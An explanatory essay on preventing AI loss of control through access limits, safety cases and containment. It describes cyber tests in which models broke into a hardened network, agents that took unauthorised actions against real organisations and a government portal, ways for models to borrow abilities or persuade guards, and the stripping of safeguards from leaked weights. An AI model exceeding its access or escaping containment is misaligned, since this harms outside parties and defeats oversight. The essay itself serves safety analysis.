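Stix and colleagues start with access because the capabilities needed for loss of control are so poorly understood. Researchers disagree about whether a system has to be able to copy itself before autonomous replication becomes a threat. Companies' warning thresholds do little to resolve this uncertainty. In 2025 Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, while Google DeepMind's was that a model had substantially accelerated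 AI progress. Deciding whether a model has crossed either threshold takes a lot of testing and judgement, whereas an administrator can check in a minute whether it has an email account.

Access is also easier to change than knowledge. A customer who discovers a problem can disconnect the account the same day, whereas removing knowledge from a model may mean training a new one.

### An assistant that sorts mail

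Suppose a company wants an AI assistant to sort incoming customer-service messages. Someone proposes giving it four affordances, perhaps because the software offers them all by default.

| Affordance | Does sorting need it? | What else would it permit? | What narrower grant would do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mail | Yes | Reading contracts, personal details and password-reset messages, and taking in instructions that a stranger has written into a message | Read-only access to the customer-service inbox, with no access to employees' own mail |
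| Sending mail | No | Passing confidential information to outsiders, or deceiving customers and staff in the company's name | None. If the company later wants replies, a fixed acknowledgement to the original sender |
| Running code | No | Almost anything the machine can reach, possibly including the other three rows | A short list of commands written by the company's engineers, such as "move this message to Billing" |
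| Creating cloud accounts | No | Renting computers, running other programs on them and giving itself wider access | None. Staff can set up any storage the assistant needs, with a spending limit |

The assistant's job also requires permission to file messages, but not to delete them. With these permissions, it can only read one inbox and move messages into a fixed list of folders. Even with terrible goals, it could do little more than misfile messages. That might matter if a report of a dangerous product ended up in the junk folder, but it is hard to see how it could lead to loss of control.

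The advice to consider every action an affordance could enable is practical for a mail account but difficult to follow for running code, because the list of possible actions has no end. A program can send mail or open accounts, so a company that lets an AI run code but refuses it the other affordances may not have restricted it at all.

Combinations of affordances pose a similar problem. An assistant can leak confidential mail only if it can both read that mail and send messages. The questions about affordances cover them one at a time, so a reviewer could approve each separately and miss the risk of combining them. Four affordances have only 11 combinations of two or more, which a careful person can check. Twenty have more than a million, so the only practical approach is to keep the list short.

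The narrow assistant is safe partly because it does so little. It can't look up a customer's order or issue a refund, and adding either ability would require another permission. Stix and colleagues accept that their limits make a system less useful, and they expect growing pressure to relax those limits.

The limits also apply only to this deployment. The model that sorts the mail may be the same one that a software firm runs with full access to its servers. Withholding an affordance therefore makes one use of a model safer, but everyone who runs the model would have to impose suitable limits to rule out every route to losing control of it.

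### From an access limit to a safety case

The company may have to convince a regulator that its limits are good enough. In fields such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts people can trust. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

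An access limit becomes a claim quite naturally. They list "constraint-based" claims as one of three types, alongside assertion-based and capability-based ones, and "the assistant cannot send mail" would be a simple example. By itself that claim doesn't show that the assistant is safe. A fuller case might begin with the claim that the assistant won't cause serious harm while sorting this company's mail, whatever its goals, and support it with four smaller claims:

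| Smaller claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The assistant can only read one inbox and move messages between existing folders | The account settings, a review of the program that carries out the assistant's choices, and tests in which every other request fails |
| Nothing serious can follow from those two actions | Expert review of the worst misfiling anyone can think of, including its effects on connected systems |
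| The assistant cannot get round the limits | Determined attempts to do so, by security testers and by the model itself with its refusals switched off |
| The limits stay in place | A log of every change to the assistant's access, and fresh tests whenever the model changes |

If all four are true, the main claim follows, because the assistant can take only harmless actions and can't acquire others.

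The first claim rests on ordinary engineering. Lee and colleagues explain that traditional safety cases work because engineers design a component to a precise specification and the same input always produces the same output. AI models don't meet these conditions, because developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. But the program around the model can meet them. If the assistant's choices pass through a few hundred lines of conventional code, engineers can inspect every line.

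The third claim, that the assistant can't get around the limits, is much harder to establish because it depends on how good the assistant is at breaking software. The company therefore has to measure one of the capabilities that limiting access was supposed to let it avoid measuring. This is still easier than judging whether a model could take over the world, because the company can build the actual barrier and let the model attack it.

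Passing such a test is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a model fails in all 300 attempts, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, by the standard rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the number of attempts. An assistant that handles thousands of messages a day has far more than 300 chances to succeed. The estimate also holds only if the model tries as hard in the test as it would in use, and a model that recognises tests may not.

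The test also has to be run on the model the company is using. Companies often build on a model that another firm maintains, and Lee and colleagues point out that the firm may change it without notice. The account settings would be the same, but the evidence that the assistant can't get around them would come from testing the old model.

### A network that held against one model

A software boundary holds only while the AI system can't break it. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results showing how quickly a system can gain that ability. It had three OpenAI models attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network containing sensitive research. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls this AISI's hardest such test to date.

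Earlier test networks had a deliberate weakness for the models to find, but Zero Energy didn't. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The models began on a machine connected to the network, with no login details for the company's systems. They had to gain administrator control of the research section without human help.

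| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successful run | No successful run |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

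The conditions favoured the models in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems were watching for an attack and responding to it.
- One set of Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
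- A configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

The error is probably the most important of these, because it means the test doesn't show whether the models could have got through the outer defences. The lack of defenders also matters, because an alert security team would have plenty of time to notice a 15-hour attack, though not every company has such a team.

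Other differences from real life are harder to weigh. The simulated network was small, used no cloud services and had no real users. It also lacked the neglected old equipment that builds up in real companies and often makes them easier to attack. AISI thinks better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

The result also doesn't show that these models could escape from every software boundary, because breaking into a company's network is different from breaking out of a well-made enclosure. The mail assistant's boundary could be a short program that accepts two commands, which gives an attacker far less to work with than a network in three sections with many services. But even a short program runs on an enormous operating system and cloud platform, and a flaw in either could be enough to let a model escape.

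The difference between the models matters more for withholding than the cost or the speed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so a company running it inside a similar network could reasonably have cited those failures in a safety case. If the company had then upgraded to GPT-6 Astra, the same claim would have been false, even with the network unchanged and no more access granted to the new model. AISI had reported the first success by any model only in April, when it described Claude Mythos Preview's success on an earlier, weakly defended network.

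So it matters how a company withholds an ability. A model on a machine with no network connection can't get online by finding a flaw in a permission setting, but if the machine is online and software blocks certain sites, a flaw in that software could be enough to let the model reach them. Both arrangements may look the same on a list of what the system can't do. Least privilege works best when the affordance is missing altogether, but most companies run AI on rented servers, where nearly every limit is a software setting.

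### When agents went beyond their access

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages released to parliament. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

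OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and left a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. It was less clear at first how far the breach extended, and in September Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

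This was nowhere near loss of control as the International AI Safety Report defines it. The agent did a routine research task, overstepped, and stopped. But it entered the portal's private files without permission, and the barrier it crossed belonged to the Australian government, not to OpenAI. When a developer connects an agent to the internet, the agent's limits are only as strong as the security of every site it can reach, and most of the people who run those sites don't know that anyone is relying on them to contain an AI.

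Something similar happened in July during AISI's own security tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a simulated hacking challenge. The models had internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

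AISI cautions that it had switched off the developers' filters and hadn't told the agents to leave the outside world alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their targets were real. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed.

The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol both occurred in a single run out of 35. If the true rate is one run in 35, a test of 20 runs would miss the behaviour more than half the time. A company could easily run such a test and cite the clean result in its safety case.

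The case also illustrates least privilege, because the agents needed much less access than they got. They had to download tools, which AISI could have installed beforehand or offered from a short list of sites. They didn't need to create accounts or message strangers. AISI already used finer network controls in its other evaluations. It now says that testers must actively justify internet access, and that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

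Evidence on whether newer models are better at respecting limits is mixed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out one kind of unauthorised activity, attacks through other people's software, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings could be correct, since a model can improve on average and get worse in one respect. They are a good reason not to base a safety case on the assumption that the model will respect its limits.

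### Why tight access is still worth having

Supporters of access limits can accept all of this and still think the limits are among the best safeguards available. Stix and colleagues expect that more advanced systems may persuade people to hand over access or find a way round the barriers, and they don't present their method as permanent protection. They claim that, other things being equal, tighter affordances and permissions make harm less likely, less severe and easier to stop.

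The July incident supports them. All 19 unauthorised actions went through the internet connection that AISI had deliberately provided. The agents ran inside a sealed-off environment that separated them from AISI's internal systems. None tried to break out, so the incident doesn't prove that the seal would have held. But without the internet connection, the agents would have had to get through a barrier before they could contact anyone outside.

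Suppose a company's AI agent tries to exceed its access 100 times in a year, and its limits stop 95% of the attempts. The company then has five incidents to deal with instead of 100. Each is probably smaller too, because an agent that starts with one inbox must gain more access before it can do serious damage than one that starts with control of the servers. For ordinary harms such as leaked files or deleted records, this is a large improvement.

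The same figures are much less comforting if a single success would let the agent escape for good. Assuming the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. The premise that an ability stays missing is true only if the barrier holds every time.

However, failed attempts also give people a chance to react. If staff notice half of them, and shut the agent down the first time they notice one, the chance that any attempt succeeds falls to about 10%. A capable agent might hide its failures better than this assumes, and it might not need many attempts. But the calculation suggests that limits are far more valuable when someone is watching them, and monitoring differed greatly between the 2026 cases. AISI's general security monitoring picked up suspicious traffic about three days after the first unauthorised action, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the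 alert. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, following a review of billions of runs. OpenAI emailed the Australian government on 10 September, and the email went unnoticed in a public inbox for a day and a half.

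## Borrowing the missing ability from tools, other models and people

A company can withhold an ability from a model and then connect the model to something that supplies that ability. An assistant that never learned pharmacology can search a drug database, pass the question to another model or ask the pharmacist on duty, all without being retrained or bypassing a safeguard. Shevlane and colleagues noted in 2023 that a model may be able to outsource an ability it lacks. A developer who says that an ability is missing therefore has to consider everything the model can call on, including its users.

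### What the parts can do together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalizes this idea. A system starts with a set of abilities and can gain more through a list of rules. Under each rule, a system with every ability in one set also gains the abilities in another. In Spera's example, a travel assistant can book a flight once it has found the best price and checked the visa requirements, but neither step is enough by itself. The *closure* of a set *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything the system can reach by starting from *A* and applying the rules until they add nothing new.

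Now take two harmless abilities, *u₁* and *u₂*, and a rule under which they jointly produce a forbidden ability *f*:

cl({*u₁*}) = {*u₁*}, cl({*u₂*}) = {*u₂*}, cl({*u₁*, *u₂*}) = {*u₁*, *u₂*, *f*}

As with the mail assistant's affordances, an inspector who approved the two agents separately would miss what they can do together. Spera admits that the example is deliberately simple and that security engineers have studied similar problems for decades. The problem matters because companies increasingly build AI systems from parts they tested separately. Steps that need several abilities at once are also common, appearing in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from public tests of tool use.

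Let *E* be everything that the tools, other AI systems and people within a model's reach can supply. A withheld ability stays missing only if it is outside cl(*A* ∪ *E*), so keeping it out of *A* is not enough. For the mail assistant that can only read one inbox and move messages between folders, *E* is nearly empty. For an agent with open internet access, *E* includes much of what anyone can do, and nobody could write down all the rules.

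Many safety tests still examine only *A*. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) criticises assessing models and other components separately. It proposes additional audits of the whole chain of components and organisations behind a service.

### What a search tool adds

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer biology questions once the researchers put the relevant text in the prompt. Retrieval software automates this by searching a library for the passages closest to a question and adding them to the prompt.

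*Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025) measures how much retrieval helps ordinary models. The researchers trained five models with increasing amounts of computation and tested each on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, with and without retrieval from the datasets used in training. They then fitted a curve to the scores without retrieval and used it to estimate how much more training a model would need to match its score with retrieval.

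| Training computation (operations) | Score without retrieval | Score with retrieval | Retrieval is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 × 10²¹ | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 times the computation |
| 1.9 × 10²² | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 times |
| 7.0 × 10²² | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 times |
| 1.7 × 10²³ | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 times |
| 7.3 × 10²³ | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 times |

The average was about 4.9 times. Larger models generally benefited less, though the second-smallest model gained the most. Even for the largest model, adding a search tool would be far cheaper than a training run nearly three times as long.

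These models had already trained on much of the text they were searching, so retrieval mostly gave them text they had seen before. A filtered model would be retrieving text about a subject that was missing from its training. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared retrieval from familiar and new text in some of its models, the largest with 3 billion parameters. Familiar text gave 72–92% of the benefit of new text. But all the text came from the same general web collection, and none of the models lacked a whole subject, so a filtered model might gain much more from new text than this suggests.

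Singh and colleagues also found that whether the benefit shrinks with scale depends on how it is measured. In their experiments, smaller models gained more in the probability they gave to the right answer, while larger and better-trained models gained more in accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The library didn't have to be huge, since one token of text per model parameter typically gave 91% of the largest improvement they saw.

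Retrieval works best when a page states the answer directly. Fang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It answered 1.5% of them correctly without retrieval and 74% with it. On graduate-level biology questions, the same method raised its score only from 46.2% to 46.7%, although the sources it could search included PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers. A stronger model might make better use of those papers, but the contrast suggests that a filter could limit expert work even in a model that can look up facts.

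Tools add less to the strongest models' exam scores, partly because these models already know so much. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% unaided and 64.7% with web search and the ability to run code, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of the results. Mythos 5 scored 59.0% unaided and 64.5% with tools, according to a reader's summary of its *System Card*. Neither comparison involved deliberately withholding a subject, so a model with such a gap could gain more from tools.

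Models can also find finished work by searching the web. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, had agents repair known faults in open-source programs. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the existing repair from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and removed the agents' internet access. Someone who looked only at the repaired programs would have credited the models with a skill they hadn't used and may not have had.

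### Calculation, memory and persistence

A language model does long multiplication by predicting digits, and it can make mistakes. If it can run code, it can get the exact answer by writing one line.

Running code can also supply some planning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes Astra playing small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. In one set of runs, Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a route-finder, added combat rules and a model of the patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against the game. A model that can describe a situation exactly can leave the search for a good sequence of moves to a program. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, though, so planning in them is much easier than planning anything that involves people.

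Memory can make an even bigger difference. The official scaffold for ARC-AGI-3 threw away a model's private reasoning after every move, and dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what happened when the company kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize later made a similar comparison with GPT-6 Astra on another set of games:

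| Reasoning effort | Score when Astra kept only the notes it chose to write | Score when Astra also kept its private reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The model was the same throughout, but someone who tested it at low effort with only notes would have concluded that it was poor at learning unfamiliar games. The figures also show that taking memory away does limit the model, at least on tasks like these. OpenAI could enforce much of that limit, because outsiders can't read Astra's private reasoning and depend on OpenAI's service to carry it over. For now, OpenAI recommends that developers keep the reasoning.

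In other fields, researchers disagree about how much the choice of scaffold matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects cases where it made a large difference (a harness is a scaffold). In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of programming tasks with one scaffold and 34% with another. In *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4%, 48.1% and 61.7% with three different scaffolds, and the better ones helped mainly on tasks with many steps. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that one scaffold helped about as much as a tenfold increase in training computation. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found that better access to tools consistently raised hacking scores.

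Liu and Han note that published differences between scaffolds can come from chance or from a scaffold being badly connected to the test. In one earlier study they cite, the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. They ran seven models in three popular scaffolds, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the hardest programming tasks, changing the scaffold altered about 13% of the outcomes, and so did repeating the run. No scaffold was consistently best. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar result for three models on 642 programming tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds 0.3%.

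Stronger models may need less help. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that scores on programming tasks ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o, depending on the scaffold, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. However, *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison of ten models in which stronger models gained less from a better scaffold when repairing bugs, but gained more when the programming was more open-ended.

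Distinguishing between having any scaffold and having an elaborate one resolves much of the disagreement. Every scaffold that Liu and Han compared runs the model in a loop, keeps a record of the work so far and provides a way to run commands. The simplest does little else, yet most models did about as well with it as with full commercial products. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to withhold persistence from a model that outsiders can call, because they can supply these basic features themselves.

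### Dividing a task between models

Other models can supply abilities that tools can't. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They observed that a highly capable model usually refuses a harmful task, while a weaker model may accept it and then fail. But many harmful tasks consist of a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful one. The capable model can do the harmless part without triggering a refusal, and the weaker model can do the harmful part.

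One of their tests used 300 programming tasks, each of which required a working program with a particular security flaw. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded, because it refused. Llama 2 70B succeeded about 3% of the time at best. When Opus wrote a secure program and Llama edited it to add the flaw, they succeeded 43% of the time. The researchers also had each model do both steps alone, to check that the improvement came from combining the models and not just from splitting the task. Opus still never succeeded, and Llama still succeeded about 3% of the time.

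Other pairs gained less. Mistral 7B went from 24% alone to 50% with Opus, while Llama 2 13B reached only 4% because it was too weak to do its own part reliably. GPT-4 judged the results, which is less reliable than using security experts. All these models are now old. In other tests, the weaker model worked out which harmless questions to ask the stronger one, so a person didn't have to decide how to split each task.

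Neither company could easily have prevented this. Opus would have had to refuse ordinary programming work, and nobody had tampered with its safeguards. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can contribute to harm in this way. Their experiment concerns misuse, but the same division of labour would help a system whose developer withheld an ability. It would need only a helper with that ability, and some suitable helpers are models anyone can download.

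In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that AI able to do everything people can do might first appear as a network of specialised agents. In their example, no single agent can produce a financial report, so one finds the company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the calculations, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. In a larger network, agents could find one another through shared protocols and borrow or buy the skills they lack.

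This is a hypothesis about the future, and the financial report is an illustration, not an experiment. But the hypothesis points to a real difficulty in monitoring abilities. A company can test a new model before releasing it, but a network may gain an ability when someone connects two existing agents or writes a better program for assigning work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for tasks that a network regularly solves but none of its members can solve alone.

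Researchers are already trying to build such networks on purpose. *Toward Collective Model Intelligence* (2026) sets out a programme for coordinating models with different strengths, including models that began as copies and diverged through further training. This variety matters because copies of one model lack the same abilities, so a team of them mostly gains time and attention. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team, according to the summary of its *System Card*.

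### People as hands

A model in a sealed computer still has at least one helper, the person reading its answers. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from If Anyone Builds It, illustrates this with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a highly intelligent AI that may talk only to a woman called Alice. Its developers hope to get miraculous new technology through her. To build that technology, Alice has to do many things she doesn't fully understand, which lets the AI act in the physical world through her.

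Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the AI need not manipulate Alice. She follows its instructions because that is her job and because following them is the only way to get any benefit from the AI. They conclude that an AI with no effect on the world is safe but useless, and that using it gives up that safety.

This argument is convincing for inventions that nobody can check, such as a new organism or a machine that works on unfamiliar principles. It is less convincing for the many things Alice can check. A computer can verify a mathematical proof even if nobody trusts its source, and a driver can see where a suggested route goes. Plenty of other valuable work can be checked, but only slowly. The system therefore need not be either useless or unsafe, but its safety depends on how much Alice can verify and whether she keeps checking after many plans have worked.

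An AI might also persuade someone to go beyond their job. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from before modern language models, describes games in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and another person played its guard. The guard had to talk to him and would receive $10 for keeping him confined. Yudkowsky talked the guard into letting him out in three of five games. Five private games are weak evidence about real AI systems, but they show that a guard who intends to refuse may still give in.

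People can supply things that software can't, such as a legal identity, a signature or laboratory work. Tomašev and colleagues consider networks of agents that set their own objectives and hand narrow jobs to human specialists. They would still count such a network as a general AI, in a weaker sense, because people are filling gaps in a plan the agents control.

### Agents that earn and spend money

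Money is an unusually flexible way to borrow missing abilities, since it can buy computing power, access to other models and human labour. In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen presented Conway, an open-source scaffold that gives an AI agent a cryptocurrency wallet. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), the agent can rent computers, buy web addresses and pay for the language model it runs on without a person approving each payment. It is also meant to edit its own code and earn enough to cover its costs. In the project's description, Wen promises a self-replicating agent with "No human operator required".

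The scaffold exists, but much of the rest has only been claimed. Tiphis wrote *Surviving as an AI Agent* in the voice of an agent that has run for more than 230 hours on Conway's servers and pays for its own computing. Nobody has independently confirmed the account. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show that the agent can earn enough to cover its computing, because the agent could have been spending money that somebody else put in its wallet.

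Conway's agents may also be less independent than described. OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, reports that Conway's cloud service is closed source and that agents reach their language models through Conway's server. If so, the company could stop an agent by refusing its requests, however much money the agent had.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what full independence would require. First, the agent's expected revenue *R* over some period has to cover its operating cost *C*:

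E[*R*] ≥ *C*

The cost includes the language model, other paid tools, rented computers, transaction fees and failed attempts. An agent that meets this condition still stops if its host switches off the machine, so to survive it has to create working copies faster than people remove them. It also has to keep changing its methods as prices, rules and defences change.

The evidence for the first condition is thin. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, about ten cents a post. They also cite tests in which agents could earn more than their running costs on a range of paid tasks. But those tests gave the agents one isolated job at a time, whereas a real business has to keep finding work and coordinate many services. Websites also use identity checks, CAPTCHAs and outright bans to keep agents out. Qu and colleagues still consider self-sufficient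 agents a near-term possibility.

AISI has tested some of the necessary skills under controlled conditions, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from the third quarter of 2025. The five best models did well at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep running there. The tests were simplified, and stronger models have appeared since, but the results suggest that an agent might be able to pay for help well before it could keep running without its owner.

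### Where borrowing goes wrong

A system that borrows an ability is usually in a weaker position than one that has it, because it needs a connection to the helper and someone can withhold that connection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that planning, memory and tools become more powerful in combination, but that the connections between them also give people a chance to intervene.

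*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* defends confinement on similar grounds. A well-designed physical box would leave an AI with no way out except through people. Developers could restrict its communication with them, for instance by allowing only the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which would slow down any attempt at persuasion. They could also ask questions that people could answer given enough time, and thoroughly check a random sample of the AI's answers. They would have to choose the sample after the AI has answered, so that it can't behave well only when it expects a check.

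Every search, payment or message to another agent passes through a system that can record it, but these records are hard to put together. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, Opus received only innocent requests, so its developer's records would have looked harmless. To detect the misuse, someone would also have had to see what the weaker model did with Opus's answers.

In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) therefore call for ways to identify agents and trace their actions across services, and for adversarial tests of several agents working together. They acknowledge that practice is less mature for groups of agents than for single agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose a more restrictive setup, in which agents trade services in a marketplace separated from the open internet. The agents would get outside information through approved gateways, and people would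 check their outputs before they affected real systems.

Hand-overs can also fail by accident. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two scaffolds gave agents a different version of a programming tool from the one the grading software used, which spoiled 13 attempts. Liu and Han found that Qwen3.8-27B did eight or nine points worse with one scaffold than with the others, apparently because that scaffold didn't let the model continue answers that had hit a length limit. A competent programmer can fix such faults once someone notices them, so the faults offer some protection against an improvised arrangement but little against one that people use every day and keep improving.

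### Which abilities are hard to replace

How easily a system can borrow an ability depends largely on whether it can specify exactly what it needs and judge whether the help is any good. It can easily do both when it needs a calculation, but it can do neither when it needs advice about a ten-year strategy.

| Missing ability | Possible source | How good a replacement it is |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about a subject | A search tool or a supplied document | Very good when a page states the answer, much worse when the question needs expert reasoning |
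| Exact calculation | A program | Nearly complete |
| Memory during a long task | A scaffold | Very good if it keeps the model's full reasoning, partial if it keeps only notes |
| A step the model refuses or can't do | Another model | Varies greatly with the pair, from 4% to 50% with Opus in Jones and colleagues' test |
| Physical work or a legal identity | A person | Good, but slow and dependent on the person's cooperation |
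| Knowing whether it is being tested | A search tool or another model | Good for background facts, poor for judging the present situation unnoticed |
| Judging a long plan | Another capable planner | Poor, unless the planner takes charge |

These judgements rest on limited evidence, especially in the last two rows, but they concern the abilities whose absence would block TakeOverBench's scenarios. AI development looks relatively easy to borrow, because many of its methods are published and a program can measure whether a change improved a model. Choosing which research to pursue is harder to outsource, but human researchers are usually available to do it.

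Situational awareness is harder to borrow because asking for it can reveal what the system is trying to do. A model could ask another model whether its current task is a test, but anyone who read the message would see that it was trying to find out. Likewise, a model that can't invent a convincing lie could request one, but the request would be better evidence of deception than the lie itself. This protection works only if someone monitors the messages.

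Tools can handle some parts of long-horizon planning. A scaffold can store a plan and keep work going for months, and a program can search through possible schedules. It is much harder to replace the judgement needed to decide which of two plans is more likely to succeed over several years, or when to abandon one. A system without that judgement would struggle to choose a good adviser, and it might be too late to change course by the time results showed that the advice was bad.

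The restricted system could also carry out short tasks for a more capable planner, doing for the planner what Alice does for the AI. If the planner is a person, somebody is still in control and the danger is misuse, but if it is another AI, the combination could become uncontrollable even though the restricted system could never have done so alone. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep more capable planners from using the restricted system. That is difficult for a company that sells access over the internet, because it often can't tell who or what is sending the requests.

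## Leaked, stolen and openly released models

A company can refuse requests to its model even when it doesn't know who is sending them, but it has no such control over a copy whose weights someone else holds.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. A few months later it published the weights of gpt-oss, and Casper and colleagues later counted more than 3 million downloads a month of the larger version. If testers had found the same fault in gpt-oss, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it, but every existing copy would have kept working.

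### What the holder of a copy can undo

Limits on access are the first to be lost, because they aren't part of the model. Permission settings, output filters and monitoring programs run on the developer's computers, so they don't apply to a copy running on someone else's. Whoever holds the copy decides whether it has an internet connection, a scaffold or a bank account.

People who have a copy of a model can fine-tune it to stop refusing requests. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned to switch off safeguards. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite a study in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else, and they note that standard tests often don't reveal such changes.

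Whoever holds a model's weights needs far fewer resources to run it than the developer needed to train it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, studied how AI companies could protect their weights. It cites reports that training GPT-4 cost $78 million, and puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

Theft undermines the argument for withholding an ability, because the ability has to stay missing for as long as *anyone* runs the system. The new holder may restore it out of malice or curiosity, and the original developer won't see what happens next. The theft itself isn't loss of control, since the thief controls the copy.

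### Open release and leaks

The simplest way for weights to leave a developer is for the developer to publish them. By July 2025 Hugging Face, a website for sharing open models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to Özcan and colleagues.

There are good reasons to publish a model's weights. Outside researchers could do safety research on DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model close to the best of its time, because they had the weights. Open models can also help defenders. After intruders got into Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff analysed the attack with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. They ran it on their own computers, so none of the attackers' data left the company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that the company found no tampering with public models.

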